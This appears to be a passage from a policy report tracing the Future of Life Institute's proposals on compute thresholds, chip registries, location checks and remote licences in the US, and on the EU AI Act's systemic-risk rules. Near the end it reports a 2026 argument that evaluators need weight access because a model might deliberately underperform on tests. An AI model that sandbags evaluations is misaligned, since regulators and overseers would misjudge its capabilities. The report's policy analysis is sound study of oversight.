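For the registry, FLI used the order's definition of a large cluster, 10^20 operations per second, but explained in a footnote why this might be too high. The time a cluster needs is the size of the run divided by the cluster's speed:

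10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

At 10^19 operations per second, the same run takes 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Finishing in one quarter requires about 1.3 x 10^19 operations per second, so FLI suggested 10^19, the nearest power of ten.

| Cluster's top speed | Equivalent in A100 chips | Time for 10^23 operations | Time for 10^25 | Time for 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 per second | 320,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 11.6 days |
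| 10^19 per second | 32,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.6 days | 116 days |
| 10^18 per second | 3,200 | 28 hours | 116 days | 3.2 years |

Chips don't reach the theoretical maximum speed used to calculate these times. At 40% of that speed, the 11.6 days become 29 and the 116 days become about 290.

This point deserved more than a footnote. A company with a cluster of 9 x 10^19 operations per second could finish a run of 10^26 operations in 13 days at full speed, or about a month in practice, on hardware that the registry would not contain. BIS would then have only the developer's own account of the run, which the registry was supposed to check. If the threshold were 10^19, an unregistered cluster would need at least 116 days for the same run, but the list of companies would be longer. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters, and FLI gave no estimate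 for the lower threshold.

Aguirre's 2025 essay, Keep the Future Human, sets its cluster threshold at 10^18 FLOP/s and its registration threshold for training runs at 10^25 FLOP. Both are a tenth of FLI's figures, 10^19 and 10^26, so under either proposal a cluster running at the threshold speed would take about 116 days to reach the training threshold. The proposals differ mainly in the duties they impose. Under the essay's appendixes, a cluster above 10^18 FLOP/s could run only with regular permission from a remote "governor", which would receive data on the cluster's activity and its requests to compute more, so an operator could no longer compute first and report afterwards. The cluster's custodian would also report the total computation to the agency that keeps the register of training runs.

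### Location checks and remote control

FLI's fifth recommendation was to verify the registry in stages. At first, buyers would regularly tell chip sellers where the chips were. Within a year, sellers would have to confirm the locations with signals, unless they obtained an exemption.

To check a chip's location, a server in a known place sends it a random challenge, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. The server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Slow networks or deliberate delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but never closer. Using several servers narrows the area. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, the estimate is good enough to tell whether a chip is still in the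 country to which its seller exported it. Anyone who copies the key can fool the check by answering from somewhere else, but James Petrie, a hardware specialist at FLI, told the magazine that NVIDIA's key is on the chip itself and is very hard to remove.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the paper FLI cites for this method, is mainly about smuggling. FLI wanted to use the method on clusters inside the United States, which is harder because a check that places a chip somewhere in Virginia can't show whether it is in a cluster of 30,000 chips or in a warehouse. BIS would still need the data centre's own count to know that.

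FLI also proposed requirements for the chips' software, though it admitted that these might go beyond BIS's powers under the order. Within a year, export-controlled chips would have to sign messages, run only approved firmware and block a return to older versions. Within two years, they would need secure boot, which stops unauthorised software from starting, and secure enclaves, which keep data on the chip private. US servers with AI chips would also have to use secure boot. FLI noted that the same mechanisms could later support licences that expire if a user does something unreported.

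By March 2025, FLI was asking for such licences. *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (Van Beek, 2025) proposed that clusters above an unspecified compute threshold should need a licence continually renewed by signals from authorised servers. The chips would switch off if a check failed or if they detected they had left an approved area. The submission's section on chips does not mention a registry or reports of training compute. The proposal is close to Aguirre's remote governor, though FLI presented it as a way to keep dangerous models from foreign adversaries.

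Security is the main objection to controls of this kind. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that compulsory location checks would give attackers a new way into American chips. The bill it criticises would require these checks on advanced chips, not reports of compute. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill cannot be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which restricts where a chip works. That is a fair defence of location checks that work by timing a signal, but it doesn't apply to FLI's March 2025 proposal, which includes both a kill switch and geofencing. An attacker who took over the authorised servers could shut down a large part of the country's AI hardware, and FLI's demand for tamper-resistant chips does not protect those servers.

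### Cost, secrecy and privacy

Industry groups replied to the proposed rule by the same deadline as FLI, so their letters do not discuss FLI's registry. Most of their objections would apply more strongly to the registry, because it would collect more information than the rule would.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) complained mainly about the work involved. BIS had estimated 5,000 hours a year for all companies together. Divided among 15 companies, this is 333 hours each, which the Chamber called BIS's maximum and its members thought too low. It is actually the lowest average the estimate allows, since fewer companies would mean more hours each. But even ten times as much, 3,330 hours, is less than two employees work in a year, and these companies can afford hundreds of thousands of chips. With so little work involved, the Chamber's request for annual reports is hard to justify, especially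 since a 10^20 cluster could start and finish dozens of reportable runs in a year. The Chamber's question about whether a company must report the same cluster again every quarter was more reasonable.

SIIA's *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), from a software trade association with nearly 400 members, asked for reports once or twice a year and warned that BIS might receive more data than it could handle. FLI's request for every input and output of every red-teaming exercise would make that more likely. SIIA also wanted BIS to adopt a common way of counting compute and recommended the Frontier Model Forum's, which leaves out discarded branches. Adopting a common method is sensible even if one disagrees with that recommendation.

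The secrecy objection is stronger. The Defense Production Act forbids publication of the information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. This largely meets the Chamber's demand for an exemption from freedom-of-information requests, but it doesn't prevent theft. A registry would put the locations of the country's largest AI clusters in one government database, and under BIS's plan reports would start with an email. SIIA was right to object to email and suggested an isolated system with strict access controls. MIRI, which supported the rule and wanted even more detail, proposed three tiers of confidentiality, with algorithmic secrets and the locations of model weights in the highest. Neither fix is expensive. With both in place, storing a list of chips and buildings seems an acceptable risk, but storing raw answers about biological weapons there would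 still be a bad idea.

How much the customer checks would intrude on privacy depends on where the threshold is set. No private individual rents 32,000 chips. But FLI left "substantial" use of cloud computing undefined, and MIRI wanted information on some customers below the reporting threshold, to catch those who split their work to avoid it. Splitting work is a real way around the rule, but preventing it means collecting data on many businesses that have done nothing reportable.

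The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* supported collecting data on the industry but opposed using compute as the trigger for reporting. Citing Hooker, the think tank preferred thresholds based on performance. Performance thresholds can't trigger a report six months before a run begins. The think tank also worried that open-source projects often have no clear owner who could report. This is a smaller problem for a run above 10^26, because the cluster has an owner who could report it.

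But better algorithms weaken the registry as well as the threshold for models. MIRI told BIS that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 4.4 x 10^24 in three years, and a cluster of 3,200 A100s could train it in about 51 days at full speed. MIRI asked BIS to revise its thresholds regularly for this reason. The threshold for clusters would have to fall along with the one for models.

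### After the order

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, before BIS had finalized its rule. The revocation ended the instruction behind the rule but left in place the Defense Production Act, which BIS had cited as its authority to collect the information.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Executive Order 14409, which Trump issued in June 2026. The order asks developers to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Taking part is voluntary, and a classified test of hacking ability decides which models qualify. Neither the request nor the choice of models depends on compute.

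FLI kept lobbying in the meantime. Jason Van Beek, its chief government affairs officer, wrote the March 2025 submission. He had advised John Thune, by then the Senate majority leader, for 20 years. FLI also disclosed in the submission that Elon Musk had funded its first research grants and was still an external adviser. Musk had founded his own AI company, xAI, by then, though the chip licences would have applied to its clusters too.

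At the state level, FLI backed two Californian bills, both of which used compute mainly to decide who was covered. SB 1047 applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write, publish and follow a safety protocol. A secondary provision, the closest the bill came to FLI's compute proposals, would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers who rented enough compute to train such a model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In a letter quoted in GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill*, he argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. In *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047*, Aguirre (2024) called the veto "incredibly disappointing" and blamed "furious lobbying" by the companies.

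Newsom signed the narrower SB 53 a year later. Its threshold is also 10^26 operations, and developers with large revenues have heavier duties. According to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, companies must publish their safety practices and report severe incidents, and employees who raise concerns get stronger protection. The law does not require developers to report how much compute they used, and it does not create a register of chips. In *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation*, Kleinman (2025), FLI's head of US policy, welcomed the law as "a landmark moment" but did not claim that FLI had shaped it.

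FLI has also fought federal attempts to stop states from passing such laws. In its newsletter, it opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 and the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. The White House later asked Congress to write a moratorium into law, and Kleinman attacked that plan in FLI's *Head of US Policy on the White House AI Legislative Recommendations*. Neither measure dealt with compute reports directly. But because no federal reporting duty remained, a ban on state laws would have left an act of Congress or a new executive order as the only ways to make reporting compulsory in the United States.

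## The EU AI Act: what the institute sought and what became law

In Brussels, FLI mainly wanted general-purpose AI to be regulated at all. The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 based its rules on how a system would be used, with stricter rules for high-risk uses, and applied them to the company that provided the finished system. A company that supplied only the model inside it had to do little more than cooperate. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal commentary on the negotiations, explains that the Commission mostly had narrow models in mind, trained for one task such as classifying images.

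FLI published its first response, the *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*, on 4 August 2021. According to its project page, *Strengthening the European Union AI Act*, FLI developed its position with researchers and think tanks such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The page also lists an October 2022 civil society letter on general-purpose systems.

In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency of the Council, where national governments negotiate, proposed leaving general-purpose AI out of the Act. The French presidency then extended some of the duties for high-risk systems to it. The Council kept that approach in December 2022, but a provider could escape the duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms. In June 2023, after ChatGPT had become famous, the European Parliament voted to put duties directly on providers of foundation models, the large models on which other companies build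 applications.

### FLI's demands in July 2023

*FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) set out what FLI wanted from the trilogue, the final negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission. Brakel and Uuk asked for one set of duties for all general-purpose systems, whether or not other companies built on them. They thought that under Parliament's text GPT-4 would count as a foundation model but Claude would not, because Anthropic offered it only as a stand-alone product. A provider could then avoid the extra duties by temporarily barring European companies from building on its model.

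This warning against classes based on business models applies less to classes based on compute, because selling a model differently doesn't change how much compute the developer used to train it.

FLI also wanted an accredited outside assessor to certify each general-purpose system before deployment. The Council would have let providers assess their own systems. Certification would have made market access conditional on approval, but FLI did not ask the EU to approve training runs. Instead, it wanted developers of all general-purpose systems to tell the new AI Office about release plans for systems still under development.

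Like FLI's April brief, the paper proposes know-your-customer checks, but model providers would carry them out instead of sellers of compute. Providers would check how their business customers used the models, and restrict or withdraw access if they found a risk.

The paper contains no compute threshold, although FLI had called for governments to monitor large training runs three months earlier. One likely reason is that the AI Act is modelled on product safety law, which concerns what companies put on the market, and a training run is not a product.

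### Where the threshold came from

Parliament's June text already tasked the proposed AI Office with issuing guidelines on what counts as a "large training run". Other nonprofits turned this into a proposal for tiers. The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown*, published on 27 September 2023, recommended three tiers with heavier duties for more general models, using training compute as a stand-in for generality until better measures existed. About ten providers would have been in the top tier.

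A month later, Bas (2023), of the policy group Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, explicitly asked for a threshold in *RCG Position Paper* and suggested starting at 10^24 FLOP, which seven models exceeded at the time. Bas cited FLI's July paper only on customer checks. The legal commentary credits the original idea to the "Center for AI Governance", but it cites a study of compute trends, so that attribution is weak. According to the same commentary, negotiators took up compute late in the talks and debated thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP.

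Spain, which held the Council presidency, brought its own three tiers of rules to the trilogue of 24 October. According to European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), all foundation models would have transparency duties, and "very capable" ones would have more. The remaining tier covered general-purpose systems used at large scale.

Google opposed the whole structure in an October paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. It argued, as Hooker did the following year, that better data and training methods loosen the link between compute and capability. It also described two models trained with the same number of FLOP, one carefully tested and the other not, to show that compute can't measure safety. That example is less damaging than Google thought, because the Spanish plan would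 have used compute to decide which developers had to test their models, and so would have required the careless developer to test.

Google preferred performance tests, which it compared to car crash tests. But it conceded that such tests were not yet established, wanted voluntary codes to define them, and objected to compulsory testing by outsiders. If the EU had agreed, it would have had no working threshold for some time.

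### The fight over exempting foundation models

A deal on tiers seemed likely after the October meeting, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). Then France, Germany and Italy objected. In a joint paper quoted in Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act update* (2023), they called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models and wanted the law to regulate applications instead.

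FLI campaigned against this in *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023). It accused the three governments of wanting to exempt foundation models from regulation entirely, which overstates their formal position. FLI argued that the practical result would be much the same because codes of conduct have no legal force. Its example was X, formerly Twitter, which had left the EU's code on disinformation. FLI also argued that companies building on a model can't repair flaws in its training data or design, and that it would be unfair to leave them with the burden. That is a good reason to regulate model providers, but it doesn't settle which providers or by what measure.

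The three governments' plan relied on model cards, which are developers' short descriptions of their own models. FLI preferred Parliament's proposed documentation, which included the resources used in training. Bas quotes the wording, which covers computing power and training time. This is the closest FLI came in Brussels to backing reports of training compute, and the duty would have applied to foundation models of any size. On 1 December, Stanford CRFM, a university research centre on foundation models, made a similar proposal for a public register in which all commercial providers would state their training compute in FLOP, hardware and training time. The centre thought this would cost providers very little, since they already track compute to manage their spending.

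Stanford's researchers wanted the stricter tier to depend on a model's effect on society, measured for example by its number of customers. The Spanish presidency's draft of 28 November, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), would have presumed a model to belong in the stricter tier if it was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP or had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. By 6 December, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) had dropped the presumption based on users and cut the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP.

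Neither draft gives a reason for the tenfold cut in the threshold. The cut mattered because GPT-4, which Aguirre put at roughly 10^25 FLOP, would have been far below the November threshold. Negotiators included the lower figure in the political agreement they reached on 8 December.

FLI has no known position on that figure. Neither its July paper nor its November campaign mentions one, and no paper on its project page has a title about the threshold. It may have expressed a view in meetings or elsewhere. It had no objection to the number itself, since in June 2024 it used 10^25 FLOP as one of several triggers for the licence it wanted Congress to create.

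### What Articles 51 and 52 require

Article 51 of the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission later decided which computations count toward that total. Heim and Koessler point out that this is only a presumption, so compute is not the sole test. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. It may consider the training data, test results, and the number of business customers and other users.

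Article 52 sets the procedure, most of which was already in the December compromise:

1. The provider notifies the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will.
2. The notice contains the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. For the compute test, that is essentially an estimate of the total.
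3. The provider can argue in the same notice that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
4. If the arguments are too weak, the Commission rejects them and the classification stands.
5. The Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk, leaving out trade secrets.

Under the November draft, the two weeks began only once a model had crossed the threshold. The final law also requires notice when a company learns that a model will cross it, so a company that sets aside enough chips for a run of 3 x 10^25 FLOP has to notify soon after making that plan, possibly months before training ends. A company that decides how long to train as it goes has more room for delay.

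The legal commentary notes that the right to contest resembles a procedure in the EU's Digital Markets Act. It spares providers a court case but puts the burden of proof on them. Someone has to show that a model trained with more compute than almost any other is harmless, and the developer is better placed than the Commission to do that.

Providers need no permission to start or continue a training run, even after giving notice. But the notice brings further duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft or attack. Providers of models below the threshold must still keep technical documentation that the AI Office can request, unless they release the models openly.

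The Act departs from FLI's July paper in several ways:

| FLI's request in July 2023 | The Act |
|---|---|
| The same duties for all general-purpose systems | Basic duties for most models, more for those with systemic risk |
| Outside certification before deployment | Providers carry out their own evaluations |
| Notice of release plans for all systems under development | Notice for models that meet or will meet the condition for systemic risk |
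| Checks on business customers throughout a system's life | No such duty |
| Access for vetted researchers | No such right |
| An independent EU agency | An AI Office inside the Commission |

Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, in *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*, confirm that the Act gives outside auditors and researchers no right of access. They also quote the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A company that trained a very large model and kept it for its own research could argue that it owed no notice. FLI's request for release plans might not have closed that gap, since such a company might have no release plans.

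The Act regulates general-purpose models directly, which was FLI's main request. FLI's staff page *Risto Uuk* says that Uuk, who now heads its European policy work, "contributed to shaping" the provisions on general-purpose AI and systemic risk. That is plausible for the principle of regulating such models, but Yoshua Bengio, the Ada Lovelace Institute and an alliance of small European technology firms also wanted this, so FLI's influence is hard to separate from theirs. There is no evidence that FLI proposed the threshold, and it had asked for a different structure from the two tiers in the Act.

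### Pressure to move the threshold

The Commission can change the figure by delegated act, a form of secondary law that Parliament and the Council can block but do not have to negotiate. This power is meant for responding to developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission may also add indicators other than compute.

Some critics wanted the 10^25 FLOP threshold raised, and others wanted it lowered. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023), the legal scholar Philipp Hacker counted GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two other models above it. He asked the Commission to lower it to 10^24 FLOP, which would have covered GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard, and cited an estimate that compliance would add only about 1% to the development cost of such models. By August 2024, Bommasani and colleagues counted eight models from seven developers above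 10^25 FLOP.

By contrast, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, called for the Commission to raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, ideally before the duties began on 2 August 2025. It argued that the lower threshold would cover less capable models than lawmakers had intended. It accepted compute as the most practical measure for the time being, since benchmarks go out of date quickly and have no standard form. It also proposed a capability test as an optional alternative and called for the Commission to stop counting compute used for synthetic data.

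In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission granted neither the higher threshold nor a full exemption for synthetic data. It is unclear whether the Commission has prepared a change since then. Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models makes the industry request look worse than it did in 2025, because most of those models would have escaped the presumption if the threshold had been 10^26 FLOP. The Commission could still have designated them individually, but it would first have needed evidence about each one.

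### Expert alerts and Commission evaluators

Designation matters more as capable models get cheaper to train. The scientific panel can start the process by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model that may pose systemic risk. The Commission's draft rules required a qualified majority of the panel's members to issue an alert. In *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024), sent on 15 November, FLI asked for a simple majority instead. FLI argued that a higher bar would only cause delay, because an alert alone doesn't classify a model.

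Article 18 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires "at least a simple majority" for an alert, which is 31 experts on a full panel of 60. This matches FLI's request but doesn't prove that FLI persuaded anyone. Other respondents may have made the same request, and the Commission does not credit FLI in the regulation. The Commission also presented the simple majority as a safeguard for providers, because an alert can have serious consequences for them, whereas FLI had presented it as a way to make alerts easier.

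FLI also wanted the AI Office to publish each alert, without naming the model or provider, along with a summary of what it decided to do about it. The regulation requires neither. FLI opposed filling vacancies from a reserve list, since a new call for applicants could find people with more recent expertise. The Commission kept the list but allowed a new call where necessary.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their availability in the EU and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In April 2026, FLI commented on draft rules for using these powers. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) supported giving evaluators access to model weights, hosting infrastructure and everything a provider's own employees can see. An evaluator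 who can only send questions to a model may not notice that it is deliberately underperforming. Uuk also supported letting the Commission make providers switch off logging that would allow providers to follow its tests, and asked for access to versions of the model without safety measures, because those measures can hide the model's capabilities.

Uuk found the draft's independence rules weaker than those for experts at the EU's medicines and food safety agencies. He wanted to bar evaluators from any current ties to model providers, including research funding and free computing access, and from taking a job with one for 12 months afterwards. But he proposed no restrictions on past ties until August 2028, because so few qualified people work outside the industry. This was looser than the draft, which took the previous 12 months into account, and would let an engineer leave a company one week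 and evaluate its model the next. After August 2028, a conflict of interest from the previous year would automatically exclude an expert.

All these proposals concern the finished model and the people who test it. Uuk did not ask for a way to check a provider's declared training compute, such as the registry of chips and clusters that FLI had requested from BIS in 2024.
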